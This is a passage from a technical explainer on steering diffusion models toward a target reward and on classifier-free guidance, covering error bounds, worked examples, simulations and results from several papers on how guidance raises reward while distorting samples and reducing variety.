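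The loss from leaving the subspace depends on how far the samples stray. When the true reward has variance 1 under the base distribution, their average distance from the subspace is of order

$$\sqrt{t_0 D} + \sqrt{\angle}\cdot\sqrt{a^2 + d},$$

where $t_0$ is the time at which the sampler stops and $\angle$ measures the mismatch between the learned subspace and the true one. The term with $t_0$ is leftover noise. Stopping later in the denoising process would remove more of it, but the score is harder to learn at very low noise levels. The term with $\angle$ grows with the target, because a small error in the angle of a subspace matters more for a longer vector. More unlabelled data reduces the mismatch. More labelled data does nothing for it.

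### When the bound implies an improvement

A bound on the gap doesn't by itself show that steering helps. If the base distribution has a mean reward of 3 and the user asks for 1, a gap of zero means steering has lowered the mean reward by 2. Conversely, a user who asks for 10 and gets 6, but would have got 0 without steering, gains 6 despite a gap of 4.

Write $B(a)$ for the bound and $\mu_0$ for the mean true reward of the base distribution. The samples have a mean reward of at least $a - B(a)$, so the theorem implies an improvement whenever

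$$B(a) < a - \mu_0.$$

In Yuan and colleagues' model, the latent variable has mean zero and the reward is linear, so $\mu_0$ is zero. The bound must therefore be smaller than the target.

This condition rules out targets that are too low as well as targets that are too high. As $a$ approaches zero, the diffusion error vanishes but the reward-estimation error does not. At very high targets the diffusion error grows with $a^2$ and overtakes $a$. To illustrate, set $d = 16$, replace the factor $O(\sqrt{d \log n_2/n_2})$ and the factor with the sixth root by 0.05 each, use $a^2 + d$ for the trace and $\max(a, 4)$ for $S(a)$, and ignore the loss from leaving the subspace:

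| Target | Reward-estimation error | Diffusion error | Guaranteed mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 2.92 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 5.00 | 4.46 |
| 16 | 0.82 | 12.80 | 2.38 |
| 20 | 1.02 | 20.00 | −1.02 |

The guaranteed mean reward is highest at a target of about 10, and the guarantee disappears before the target reaches 20. The actual mean reward could be higher than the guaranteed value, and could keep rising after that value starts to fall.

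The value of 0.05 for the diffusion factor is also very optimistic. If every hidden constant were 1, a million unlabelled examples with $d = 16$ and $D = 64$ would give a factor of 0.66, and the bound would not imply an improvement at any target. Reaching 0.05 would take about five trillion examples. Yuan and colleagues say they didn't try to make their error bounds as tight as possible. It is better to use the theorem to understand how the errors scale than to predict how large they are.

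The same model permits a more direct calculation if the sampler is exact. Yuan and colleagues give the distribution of the latent variable conditional on a pseudo-label, and the mean true reward follows from it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{P_a}[f^*] = a\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f^*, \hat f)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat f) + \nu^2},$$

where $\nu^2$ is the variance of the pseudo-label noise and the covariance and variance are those under the base distribution. With an exact sampler, a positive target therefore raises the true reward whenever the two rewards are positively correlated, as tilting did in the earlier example. This is a much weaker requirement than the bound imposes.

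Suppose the true reward is one latent coordinate, $z_1$, and the reward model mistakenly learns $z_1 + 0.5z_2$. Without pseudo-label noise, a target of 5 gives an average true reward of 4. The mistake lowers the true reward by exactly as much as random label noise with standard deviation 0.5 did in the toy example. Unlike that noise, it also shifts the outputs by two standard deviations along $z_2$, which makes them less realistic without raising the true reward.

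The example also shows where the bound is loose. At a target of 0, the true reward averages 0, so there is no gap. The reward-estimation error is still 0.36 because it averages the absolute values of the reward model's errors, so positive and negative errors don't cancel.

Li and colleagues state a result about improvement, assuming that the loss from leaving the subspace is negligible and that the number of labelled examples, $n_2$, grows more slowly than the cube root of the number of unlabelled examples, $n_1$. Under these assumptions, a target slightly above the average reward of the labelled data gives samples whose mean true reward is at least that average. With a million unlabelled examples, the cube root is 100. The restriction on $n_2$ serves only to make the diffusion error small next to the reward-estimation error, and extra labels can't hurt. The paper prints the required margin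 above the average as $(d/n_2)\sqrt{\log n_2}$, but its own bound supports a larger margin, of order $d\sqrt{\log n_2/n_2}$.

Li and colleagues also extend the theory to labels that only record which of two outputs a person preferred. They assume that the probability of preferring an output is its exponentiated reward divided by the sum of both outputs' exponentiated rewards. They fit the reward model to the choices by maximum likelihood, and the bound on the gap has almost the same form as before. Comparisons give information about differences in reward but not its absolute level, so the theory needs an extra assumption to fix the scale on which the user sets the target.

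### A simulation in which the reward rises and then falls

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with $d = 16$ and $D = 64$. The latent variable was standard normal, and the true reward was linear in a randomly chosen direction. They fitted the reward model by ridge regression. Li and colleagues give the penalty for leaving the subspace as five times the squared distance from it. To learn the score, Yuan and colleagues trained a small U-Net, a network common in image generation.

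For low targets, the mean true reward rose almost in proportion to the target. As the target increased further, the mean true reward levelled off and then fell. The rewards of individual samples also became more spread out, and most were below the target. Over the same range, the distribution shift and the distance from the subspace grew. The curves are averages over five runs.

The exact calculation above shows that, with any reasonable reward model, exact conditional samples would have kept improving in proportion to the target and stayed in the subspace. So the conditional distribution did have a higher mean reward, but the trained sampler didn't reach it.

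How steeply the reward falls depends on the penalty that the researchers chose. A sample that gains 5 within the subspace loses all of it by straying a distance of 1, a quarter of the length of a typical training example. Leftover noise with a variance of 0.01 in each of the 48 directions outside the subspace lowers the reward by 2.4 on average. The simulation therefore shows that a trained sampler strays more as the target rises, but not how much a real user would lose, because that depends on how quickly the real reward falls away from the data.

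### Images steered toward a known reward

The other experiment used Stable Diffusion v1.5, a text-to-image model. To compare predicted and true rewards, Yuan and colleagues needed a true reward that they could compute for any image. They took ResNet-18, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and replaced its last layer with a randomly weighted one that outputs a single number. When they looked at high- and low-scoring images, the reward seemed to be higher for colourful natural scenes than for dull or monochrome ones, though nobody had designed it to measure anything.

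They then computed this reward for the training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and added noise with a variance of 0.01 to the rewards. For the learned reward, they trained a second network $\mu$ to predict these noisy rewards from images with varying amounts of diffusion noise.

The test didn't follow the four-step method. To avoid retraining Stable Diffusion, the researchers left out pseudo-labelling and conditional training, and instead added a gradient term at each sampling step:

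$$\lambda\,\big(a - \mu(x_t)\big)\,\nabla_x \mu(x_t).$$

They call $\lambda$ the guidance level. The term pushes the image toward a higher predicted reward when the prediction is below the target, and toward a lower one when it is above. This kind of gradient guidance introduces approximation errors of its own, so the experiment tests the general idea of a target reward more than the theorem.

Yuan and colleagues generated 100 images from the prompt "A nice photo" for each combination of five guidance levels (25, 50, 100, 200 and 400) and five target rewards (1, 2, 4, 8 and 16). At every guidance level, a higher target raised the predicted reward but also widened the gap between the predicted and true rewards. They conclude that the user has to choose a target that balances the two effects.

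The formula suggests that the target and the guidance level have partly the same effect. While the predicted reward is near zero, raising the target from 1 to 16 makes the push 16 times as strong, and so does raising the guidance level from 25 to 400. Raising the target in this experiment therefore also strengthens the guidance, and the results can't fully separate the two effects.

Another complication is that the reward network was trained on CIFAR-10 images but scored pictures from Stable Diffusion, which are much larger and more varied. This mismatch probably causes some of the network's error at every target. It doesn't explain the more important finding that the error grew with the target.

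Yuan and colleagues also generated series of images with the random noise held fixed, a guidance level of 100 and target rewards from 2 to 10. For prompts such as a cat with a glass of water, the images became more colourful but worse in quality as the target rose. The researchers chose these settings after some tuning and picked typical examples, so the series illustrate the effect but do not measure it.

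Li and colleagues add a test in which a flawed reward model can't explain the result, because the training data included actual returns. They reproduced Decision Diffuser, a diffusion model that generates a whole run of a task for a target return, then uses a separate network to infer the actions. The task was to make a simulated one-legged robot hop, and the training data mixed mediocre and expert runs. The average return achieved over ten runs fell once the target exceeded 320, although the theoretical maximum was 400.

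### Theory without a reward model or a flat subspace

The sixth root in the diffusion error depends on normal data and a linear reward. Yuan and colleagues also derive a bound for general neural networks and a smooth reward of any shape. It still assumes a flat subspace, and its rates are much worse. Apart from the loss from leaving the subspace, the gap is then of order

$$S(a)\left(n_2^{-\alpha/(2\alpha+d)} + n_1^{-2/(3(d+6))}\right),$$

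up to logarithmic factors, where $\alpha$ measures the smoothness of the reward. With $d = 16$ and $\alpha = 2$, halving the part that depends on labels takes about 1,000 times as many of them. Halving the part that depends on unlabelled data takes more than eight billion times as much. In the linear model with normal data, the corresponding factors are about 4 and 64.

Fu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveil Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-free Guidance*, drop the reward model and analyse a diffusion model that learns directly from labelled pairs by Ho and Salimans' training method. They assume only that the density of the data given the label meets a precise smoothness condition. Their error rate for learning the conditional distribution matches a lower bound that holds for every possible method, so no other method could improve on the rate without further assumptions. They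 then apply this result to reward-conditioned generation from a fixed dataset and bound the gap to the target.

Dropping the reward model removes the reward-estimation error, but it has two drawbacks. Every training example now needs a label, so a large unlabelled collection no longer helps. The model also conditions on the noisy measurements themselves, which brings back the shrinkage that pseudo-labels mostly remove.

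Despite the paper's title, its theory doesn't cover strong guidance. Fu and colleagues analyse a sampler that follows only the learned conditional score, which corresponds to a guidance weight of 0 in Ho and Salimans' formula. Their result is about how well the model learns the conditional distribution, and doesn't address what happens when a user exaggerates the effect of the label.

Tang, Lin and Yang (2025) prove in *Conditional Diffusion Models are Minimax-Optimal and Manifold-Adaptive for Conditional Distribution Estimation* that conditional diffusion models achieve the best possible error rate when the data distribution changes smoothly with the condition. They also prove that these models adapt to data on a *manifold*, a surface that may be curved, which is a more realistic assumption than a flat subspace. But smooth change only helps at targets near some of the training labels, so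 it doesn't determine what outputs with a reward far above all the labels would look like.

Extrapolation of that kind remains the main obstacle in practice. In *Support-Proximity Augmented Diffusion Estimation for Offline Black-Box Optimization*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues call it the fundamental challenge of designing from a fixed dataset. They also point out that going from a score to a design, as reward conditioning does, is ill-posed. Many designs can share a score, and the data contain no examples to narrow the choice when the target score is higher than any in the dataset.

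*Bridging Model-Based Optimization and Generative Modeling via Conservative Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) proposes fine-tuning a pre-trained diffusion model with separate penalties for doubtful reward estimates and invalid designs. For the first, a conservative reward model lowers its estimates where labelled data are scarce. For the second, a KL penalty keeps the fine-tuned model close to the pre-trained one, and is strictest for outputs outside the range of valid designs, such as DNA sequences unlike any human ones. An output may need only one of these penalties, since a realistic DNA sequence can still be unlike any that a lab has measured.

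## Class guidance in image models: what goes up and what is distorted

Most image models take a class label or text prompt rather than a target reward, and guidance exaggerates the effect of that label or prompt. Users want realistic images that clearly match the label, but they rarely define this as a reward. From a general formula for how much reward a guided sampler gains, Jiao and colleagues derived a quantity that classifier-free guidance improves on average.

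### The effect of a small push

Let time $t$ run from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (finished output), and suppose the sampler has reached a noisy output $y$. Write $R_t(y)$ for the average final reward if it continues from there without guidance. Bayes' rule gives

$$R_t(y) = \mathbb{E}_p[r]\,\frac{p^r_t(y)}{p_t(y)},$$

where $p_t$ is the density of noisy outputs from the base distribution, and $p^r_t$ is the density after adding the same noise to the reward-weighted distribution. The expected reward is therefore high at noisy outputs that are more common under the reward-weighted distribution than under the base. Taking the logarithm and then the gradient gives

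$$\nabla \log R_t(y) = s^r_t(y) - s_t(y),$$

the difference between the scores of the two distributions.

Now add a fixed vector $g$ to the score for a short time $\Delta t$, then continue without guidance. The push moves the output by about $g\,\Delta t/t$, so the expected reward changes by about

$$\frac{\Delta t}{t}\,R_t(y)\,\big\langle s^r_t(y) - s_t(y),\; g\big\rangle.$$

The angle brackets denote the dot product, which measures how well the push lines up with the score difference. A push in the direction of the score difference raises the expected reward, a push in the opposite direction lowers it, and a push at right angles has no effect to first order.

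### The exact gain

The guidance term can be the difference between the reward-weighted score and the base score, multiplied by a guidance weight $w$ and added to the base score. The sampler then produces the base distribution when $w = 0$ and the reward-weighted distribution when $w = 1$, because at $w = 1$ the sum equals the reward-weighted score.

The result for one small push doesn't settle what happens when the sampler pushes all the time, because each push changes where the later ones start. But Jiao and colleagues prove an exact formula for the total gain. Writing $Y^w_t$ for the guided output at time $t$,

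$$\mathbb{E}[r(Y^w_1)] - \mathbb{E}[r(Y^0_1)] = \int_0^1 \frac{w}{t}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[R_t(Y^w_t)\,\big\|s^r_t(Y^w_t) - s_t(Y^w_t)\big\|^2\Big]\,dt.$$

Without guidance, $R_t$ stays constant on average during sampling because it already averages over all the ways sampling could continue. Guidance moves the output in the direction that increases $\log R_t$, which adds reward at the rate inside the formula's integral. No factor in that integral is negative, so guidance with any positive weight gives a higher average reward than unguided sampling, unless the reward is constant.

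For example, let the base distribution be a standard normal and the reward $e^x$. The score difference is then $\sqrt t$ everywhere, and the guided outputs are normal with mean $w$ and variance 1. The mean reward rises from $e^{1/2} \approx 1.65$ to $e^{w+1/2}$, which is about 4.48 at $w = 1$, and the integral gives exactly this gain.

At weight 1, the mean reward is $\mathbb{E}[r^2]/\mathbb{E}[r]$, with both averages taken under the base distribution. If the reward is 1 or 3 with equal odds, the mean rises from 2 to $5/2 = 2.5$. Adding 10 to every reward leaves the ranking of the outputs unchanged, but the mean rises only from 12 to $145/12$, a gain of 0.083. The weights are now 11 and 13 instead of 1 and 3, so the reward-weighted distribution is much closer to the base.

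### When the formula applies

The theorem requires a positive reward with a finite mean, exact scores, and a sampler that adds fresh noise and takes infinitely many tiny steps. (The paper also stops just before $t = 1$ and measures the expected reward of the clean output at that point.)

Jiao and colleagues replace a reward $r$ that can be negative with $e^{\beta r}$. The guarantee then covers the mean of the exponential, which a few very high rewards can dominate. At weight 1 the mean of $r$ itself must also rise, because the outputs follow the reward-tilted distribution. At other weights the formula doesn't guarantee this.

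Jiao and colleagues bound the KL divergence between the outputs of a real sampler with $N$ steps and the ideal outputs. More steps shrink part of the bound, but not the part that comes from errors in the learned scores, which grows with the square of the guidance weight when the weight is high. Strong guidance can also make the score errors themselves larger, because the bound measures them at the outputs that the guided sampler visits, where the network may have seen few training examples.

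The formula compares guided sampling with unguided sampling. It doesn't show that a higher weight always earns more than a lower one, because the average inside the integral depends on the guided path, which changes with the weight. Suppose there are only three possible outputs, at different points on a line:

| Output | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 |

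The base distribution has a mean reward of 0.65. Guidance with weight 1 raises it to 2.3, mostly by making the rare output at −1, which has a reward of 10, much more common. As the weight grows without limit, the mean falls to 1, even though every score is exact. This is still above 0.65, as the theorem requires. The mean falls because early in sampling, when the output is almost pure noise, the expected reward increases toward the right, where half of all outputs lie. Strong guidance therefore moves the sample to the right immediately, and it almost never reaches the output at −1.

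### What classifier-free guidance lowers

The natural comparison for class guidance is plain conditional sampling, so the conditional distribution $p(x \mid c)$ replaces the base distribution. Jiao and colleagues also use a version of their formula for a positive cost instead of a reward, in which the guidance points away from the cost-weighted distribution.

They choose the cost $1/p(c \mid x)$, the reciprocal of the probability that a classifier assigns to the requested class. Bayes' rule gives

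$$p(x \mid c)\cdot\frac{1}{p(c \mid x)} = \frac{p(x)}{p(c)},$$

so weighting the conditional distribution by this cost gives back the unconditional distribution. The guidance term is then $w$ times the conditional score minus the unconditional score, exactly as in Ho and Salimans' formula. It follows that classifier-free guidance with any positive weight lowers the expected reciprocal of the classifier probability, and the same kind of integral gives the size of the drop. (A bullet point in the paper's introduction has the direction the wrong way round, but the corollary and the experiments agree that the reciprocal falls.)

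The mean reciprocal can fall without the mean probability rising. Suppose half the images have a probability of 0.9 and half have 0.1, so the mean probability is 0.5 and the mean reciprocal is 5.6. If every image had a probability of 0.4 instead, the mean reciprocal would fall to 2.5, but the mean probability would fall too. Removing images that look nothing like the class lowers the mean reciprocal a lot, while making a good image better hardly changes it.

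When the images contain even a trace of noise, the mean reciprocal under plain conditional sampling is exactly $1/p(c)$. With 1,000 equally common classes it is 1,000, even if almost every image has a probability close to 1. In that case, a tiny share of images with very low probabilities must account for nearly all of the average. Guidance could remove most of those images, and so greatly reduce the average, without changing the typical image much.

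Jiao and colleagues first tested the result on numbers drawn from two equally common classes, one a standard normal and the other an even mixture of normals centred on −1 and 1. At each guidance weight they tried, from 0.01 to 10, they generated 10,000 samples from the mixture and compared each with an unguided sample that started from the same noise. The average reciprocal of the classifier probability fell as the weight increased, but at every weight some guided samples had a lower classifier probability than their unguided counterparts.

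The same pattern appeared with a pre-trained diffusion model on ImageNet, using 20 images for each of the 1,000 classes. This is weaker evidence for the theorem because the probabilities came from a separate image classifier, Inception v3, whereas the theorem concerns the ideal classifier defined by Bayes' rule. A sample this small would also probably miss the very rare images that dominate the ideal average.

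Jiao and colleagues point out that Wu and colleagues earlier proved a stronger result for some mixtures of normals, namely that guidance never lowers the classifier probability of an individual sample. The one-dimensional test shows that this doesn't hold for every mixture.

### Why guidance misses the tilted distribution

Guidance was originally meant to sample from the density $p(x \mid c)\,p(c \mid x)^w$, a tilted distribution whose reward is the logarithm of the classifier probability. *What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) proves that it does not sample from this density. If it did, raising the weight $w$ could never lower the mean classifier probability.

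The cause, as in the earlier toy example, is that guidance combines the scores of two noisy distributions instead of using the score of the tilted distribution with noise added. The simplest case has two classes that never overlap. Every possible image of the requested class then has a classifier probability of 1, so the tilted distribution equals the conditional distribution at every weight. But guided samples still move to the edge of the class that is farthest from the other class, which reduces variety without raising the classifier probability. This happens because the two classes do overlap at high noise levels, where an image is easier to classify if it lies farther from the other class. Guidance pushes samples in that direction, even though the difference in ease of classification disappears once the noise is gone.

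Chidambaram and colleagues describe how a sample gets there. It passes through three kinds of region:

- **Where it looks like the other class**, the unconditional score points toward that class, and guidance subtracts it. The two effects add up to a very strong push toward the requested class.
- **Where both classes are about equally likely**, the pulls of the two classes cancel in the unconditional score. What remains is $1+w$ times the conditional score, which is still a strong push.
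- **Where it clearly belongs to the requested class**, the two scores are nearly equal and guidance almost vanishes.

With a high guidance weight, the sample is moving so fast by the time guidance fades that it overshoots the class. The ordinary conditional score then pulls it back, and it stops near the far edge of the class.

For classes that occupy the intervals from $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_2$ and from $-\alpha_2$ to $-\alpha_1$, they prove that with high probability the sample ends within a distance of order $1/\sqrt{\ln w}$ of $\alpha_2$. This bound shrinks so slowly that halving it requires raising the weight $w$ to its fourth power, for example from 10 to 10,000. The proof covers only one-dimensional data, large weights and the deterministic sampler, which adds no fresh noise.

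Classes without edges have a similar problem. For two normal classes centred on −1 and 1, each with variance 1, guided samples move out to a distance of order $\sqrt w$, much farther than the tilted distribution moves. For the class centred on 1, a weight of $w = 8$ moves the median from 1 to about 1.75 in the tilted distribution, and to about 3.4 when the guidance equation is solved.

The choice of sampler also changes the result. In the toy example with a target of 2 and a weight of 1, a sampler that adds fresh noise gives a mean of 1.92 and a variance of 0.08. This is closer to the intended density than the deterministic sampler's result, but does not match it. Chidambaram and colleagues credit Bradley and Nakkiran with first showing that the two samplers behave differently under guidance.

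### Errors in the score

A sample that overshoots the class returns to it when the scores are exact, but may not when they are learned, because the overshoot takes it into regions where the network has seen almost no data. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that this can happen at any average score error above zero. For each error level, they construct two classes and a pair of slightly wrong scores for which sufficiently strong guidance almost always produces off-support samples.

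In their construction, one class is uniform on the interval from 1 to 2 and the other on the interval from −2 to −1. The learned scores are exact up to a distant threshold and wrong beyond it. The average error is tiny because noisy data almost never lie past the threshold. But the guided sample crosses the threshold as it moves outward, and the wrong scores then cancel all movement, so the sample stays there.

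This proves that a small average error doesn't make strong guidance safe, but not that every score error leads to off-support samples. The proof also requires the threshold, $\ln(w)/32$, to be at least 2, so the guidance weight $w$ must be at least $e^{64}$, or about $6 \times 10^{27}$, whereas image models use weights below about 20.

The experiments are more useful for judging realistic weights. Chidambaram and colleagues first sampled from one of two separate squares, using scores estimated from random draws. A weight of 3 concentrated the samples without sending them far past the square. At higher weights, the samples overshot and came back, and more of them ended outside the square. A weight of 3 also looked best for MNIST handwritten digits, where they tracked each sample's position along the line from the average image of the other digits to the average image of the requested one.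 They therefore suggest using the highest weight at which samples approach the class without overshooting.

That rule failed on ImageNet, where samples showed no overshoot even at extreme weights, probably because the classes are not so neatly separated. For ImageNet, they suggest instead using the highest weight that keeps pixel values within the valid range of 0 to 255. This picked the best-looking setting they tried for tigers and peacocks. For killer whales and porcupines, that same setting already gave invalid pixel values, and for basketballs the images were poor at every weight. The test covered only a few classes, with about 50 images each, so the rule is only a starting point for tuning.

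### Exaggerated features and a favoured image

These proofs assume that the unconditional model captures every class perfectly. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, argue that this is unrealistic because unconditional image models produce much worse images than conditional ones. They instead model the unconditional distribution as a single normal distribution and the requested class as a mixture of several. Each component represents one kind of image in the class, such as a dog facing left or a dog facing right. The components all have the same covariance as the unconditional distribution and lie equally far from its centre.

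This model gives an exact expression for the distribution of guided samples. Write $\gamma = 1+w$, so that $\gamma = 1$ means plain conditional sampling. The guided density is the product of two factors:

1. **A magnified mixture.** Each component moves $\gamma$ times as far from the centre, and its variance also grows by a factor of $\gamma$.
2. **A concentration factor.** This is largest at the output that the sampler produces when the starting noise is exactly zero, and it shrinks for outputs that come from larger starting noise.

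Both factors come from the same calculation. Multiplying the guidance by $\gamma$ gives exactly the movement needed to sample the magnified mixture, but only if the starting noise has $\gamma$ times its usual variance. The sampler starts from ordinary noise, which is too concentrated around zero, so its outputs are too concentrated around the output it produces from zero noise.

In one dimension, the formula is easy to evaluate for a class that is an even mixture of normals centred on −3 and 3, each with variance 1. At $\gamma = 3$, magnification alone would move the right-hand component to 9, but the concentration factor brings the median of the outputs on the right down to about 8.1. These outputs are far outside the typical range of the class, which matches the exaggerated features people see in strongly guided images.

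Pfrommer and colleagues also prove that the concentration factor is never narrower than a normal distribution with the covariance of a single component. They conclude that guidance reduces variety only to a limited extent. But this bound doesn't stop a whole component from disappearing, because magnification keeps moving the components apart. Suppose that 60% of the class belongs to the component at 3 and 40% to the one at −3. The same calculation then gives the smaller component a share of

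$$\Phi\big(\sqrt{\gamma}\;\Phi^{-1}(0.4)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. This approximation is very accurate when the components are well separated.

| $\gamma$ | Ho and Salimans' weight $w$ | Share of the smaller component |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 40% |
| 4 | 3 | 31% |
| 12 | 11 | 19% |
| 100 | 99 | 0.6% |

Variety therefore falls only moderately at the guidance weights used in practice, but the smaller component disappears as the weight grows. If the two components start with equal shares, they keep them in this one-dimensional model, because the zero-noise output lies exactly halfway between the components.

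Pfrommer and colleagues looked for these effects in Stable Diffusion 1.5, the more recent text-to-image model FLUX-Klein-9B, and models they trained on ImageNet. They grouped the generated images into clusters. When they increased the guidance weight, each cluster moved farther from the average unconditional image, as magnification predicts, but had no net movement along random directions.

To test the concentration factor, they chose prompts for which FLUX produced two kinds of image about equally often without guidance, such as a flower in either of two colours. They generated images from the same 512 starting noises at each weight. The kind that matched the zero-noise image became more common as $\gamma$ rose to 12, though the other kind didn't vanish. FLUX often produces garbled images from noise that is exactly zero, so they approximated the zero-noise image by removing only the coarse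 patterns from the noise.

The test supports the predicted direction of the change, and a match in direction is harder to explain by chance than a general loss of variety. The model is still simplified. Pfrommer and colleagues acknowledge that the unconditional distribution should have a much larger covariance than any one component. They also expect guidance to help less if unconditional models improve.

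Guidance distorts images even though they have many thousands of dimensions, and some theory suggests that these distortions should fade in high dimensions. According to Pfrommer and colleagues, Pavasovic and colleagues found that for a mixture of two clusters, the overshoot and the loss of variance vanish as the number of dimensions grows. One possible reason for the mismatch is that learned models have errors the theory leaves out. Another is that realistic images may vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels, as in Yuan and colleagues' model.

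### Guidance on tokens

Some diffusion models generate *tokens*, the separate units that make up text and some encodings of images, instead of continuous numbers. In *masked diffusion*, the sampler starts with every token hidden and reveals them one by one. In *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models*, He, Rojas and Tao (2025) solved the guided process for outputs of one or two tokens, assuming exact scores and no error from finite steps.

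With a single token, guidance samples exactly from the tilted distribution. Tokens that occur only in the requested class keep their relative frequencies, while tokens that other classes share become rarer as the weight increases. If the classes share no tokens with the requested class, guidance has no effect. This differs from the continuous case, where Gaussian noise makes separate classes overlap and guidance pushes samples to the edge.

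With two tokens, guidance misses the tilted distribution again. Suppose the requested class contains the words "aa" and "bc", equally often, and another class of the same size contains only "ab". Both words in the requested class have a classifier probability of 1, so the tilted distribution keeps them equally common at every weight. But guidance acts on one token at a time. If the sampler reveals the first letter first, "a" looks like weak evidence for the class, because the other class uses it too, so guidance favours "b". He and colleagues' formula gives "aa" and "bc" frequencies in the ratio

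$$1 + \left(\tfrac13\right)^w : 2.$$

At a weight of 3, "bc" makes up 66% of the outputs, and its share approaches two thirds as the weight grows. Guidance again reduces variety without raising the classifier probability, because it scores an unfinished word as if the remaining letter would follow its usual distribution.

He and colleagues also show that the guided process changes at a rate that grows exponentially with the weight. Their 50-step simulations matched the theory at low weights but not at high ones. They suspect the sampler's steps were too coarse for such rapid changes.

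### Learning the guidance weight

One way to correct the sampler so that it reaches the tilted distribution is to run many samples in parallel and repeatedly reweight them. In *Learn to Guide Your Diffusion Model*, Galashov, Pokle and colleagues (2025) consider such corrections to require too much computation for large models, and instead train a small network to choose the guidance weight.

They start from the observation that a little guidance often makes the generated images as a group more similar to real ones, even though in theory any guidance moves an exact sampler away from the conditional distribution. They infer that guidance partly corrects errors in the learned score. On this view, the best guidance weight is the one that corrects those errors most accurately, and it may depend on the prompt and the noise level.

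Training the network starts with adding a lot of noise to a real image. Some of the noise is then removed with guidance, and the result is compared with the same image with the smaller amount of noise added directly. If the guided step were perfect, the two would have the same distribution. Training adjusts the network's weights to bring the two distributions as close together as possible, while the diffusion model stays fixed.

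Galashov and colleagues measure success with two standard scores. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the features of generated and real images, and a lower value means that the two collections are more alike. The Inception Score is higher when a classifier is confident about each image and the images cover many classes. These were the results on small ImageNet pictures:

| Guidance weight | FID | Inception Score |
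|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.46 | 43.5 |
| 0.25 throughout | 2.40 | 66.7 |
| 0.95, at middle noise levels only | 2.11 | 71.6 |
| Learned for each noise level | 2.07 | 76.7 |
| Learned for each noise level and class | 1.99 | 73.6 |

Most of the improvement over a constant weight comes from using guidance at the right noise levels. Switching guidance off at the highest and lowest noise levels achieves nearly as much as learning the weights. Adapting the weight to the class lowers the FID only a little more, although the learned weights differ widely between classes. The network uses no guidance for prairie chickens and an unusually high weight for paintbrushes.

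The conflict between realism and reward is clearer in the results on text prompts, where the reward is the CLIP score, a learned model's estimate of how well an image matches its prompt. Galashov and colleagues trained one set of weights only to match real images, and another to both match real images and raise the CLIP score.

| Guidance weight | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.7 | 0.278 |
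| 7.5 throughout | 31.2 | 0.306 |
| Learned, to match real images | 18.0 | 0.295 |
| Learned, with the CLIP score as an added reward | 28.4 | 0.306 |

Compared with no guidance, the weights that match real images improve both the CLIP score and the FID, so the reward can rise somewhat without a loss of realism. Raising the CLIP score further, from 0.295 to 0.306, increases the FID by more than 10 points. At that higher score, the learned weights only equal constant guidance on CLIP, though their FID is slightly better. The comparison includes only one constant weight, 7.5, and a lower one might have given a better balance. The CLIP score is also itself a learned reward, so a higher score doesn't guarantee that people would think the images fit their prompts better.

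## Image models pushed by the gradient of a reward model

Class labels and prompts specify only some of what users want from an image. A *reward model* is a separate network, often trained on people's choices between images, that scores finished images. ImageReward, for example, takes a prompt and an image and predicts how much people would like it. Because the reward model is a network, a sampler can compute which small changes to an image would raise its score and push the image in that direction. The usual aim is to sample from the reward-tilted distribution, but practical samplers can produce a very different distribution, even when the reward has no errors.

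### What exact guidance requires

The reward model scores finished images, while the sampler has to choose a direction when the image is still noisy. Let time run from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (finished image), as before. To sample exactly from the tilted distribution with constant $\beta$, the sampler needs

$$h_t(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta r(X_1)} \mid X_t = x\big],$$

the expected exponentiated reward of the finished image $X_1$, given the current noisy image $x$. The guidance term is the gradient of $\log h_t(x)$, which is the term from Jiao and colleagues' formula with $e^{\beta r}$ as the reward and a weight of 1.

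The expectation is over every finished image the noisy image could become, so estimating it well requires completing the image many times at every step. Practical samplers instead draw $k$ possible finished images, which I'll call guesses, and average their exponentiated rewards. This average is a *plug-in estimate*, and $k$ is often 1.

With one guess, the logarithm cancels the exponential, and the guidance is $\beta$ times the gradient of the guess's reward. The randomness averages out over many small steps, leaving the gradient of $\beta\,\mathbb{E}[r(X_1)\mid X_t=x]$, which is not the gradient of $\log h_t$. A shortcut that takes even less compute is to score the average of all the possible finished images, which the diffusion model can estimate in one pass.

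### What one guess does to the reward

Dandapanthula and Boffi worked out the effect of this shortcut exactly for a normal base distribution and the reward $r(x) = -(x-a)^2$, which peaks at $a$. In one dimension, with base variance $\sigma^2$, exact tilting moves the mean a fraction

$$\frac{2\beta\sigma^2}{1+2\beta\sigma^2}$$

of the way to the peak and divides the variance by $1+2\beta\sigma^2$. With one guess, the fraction is

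$$\sqrt{\pi\beta\sigma^2}\; e^{-\beta\sigma^2}\, \mathrm{erfi}\big(\sqrt{\beta\sigma^2}\big), \qquad \mathrm{erfi}(z) = \frac{2}{\sqrt\pi}\int_0^z e^{s^2}\,ds,$$

and the variance shrinks by a factor of $e^{2\beta\sigma^2}$. These results assume that the sampler's noise schedule makes the finished output independent of the starting noise.

Take a base distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, a constant of 1, and a reward that peaks at 3:

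| Sampler | Mean output | Variance | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0 | 1 | −10 |
| Exact tilt | 2 | 0.333 | −1.33 |
| One guess | 3.23 | 0.135 | −0.19 |

The shortcut raises the reward by more than the user asked for, but it makes the outputs less varied and moves them past the peak. In this example the reward is the true one and the score is exact, so the reward hacking comes entirely from the sampler.

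When $\beta = 1$, tilting maximises mean reward minus KL divergence. The exact tilt scores −3.55 on this quantity and the shortcut scores −5.97, because the shortcut's KL divergence is 5.78, compared with 2.22 for the exact tilt.

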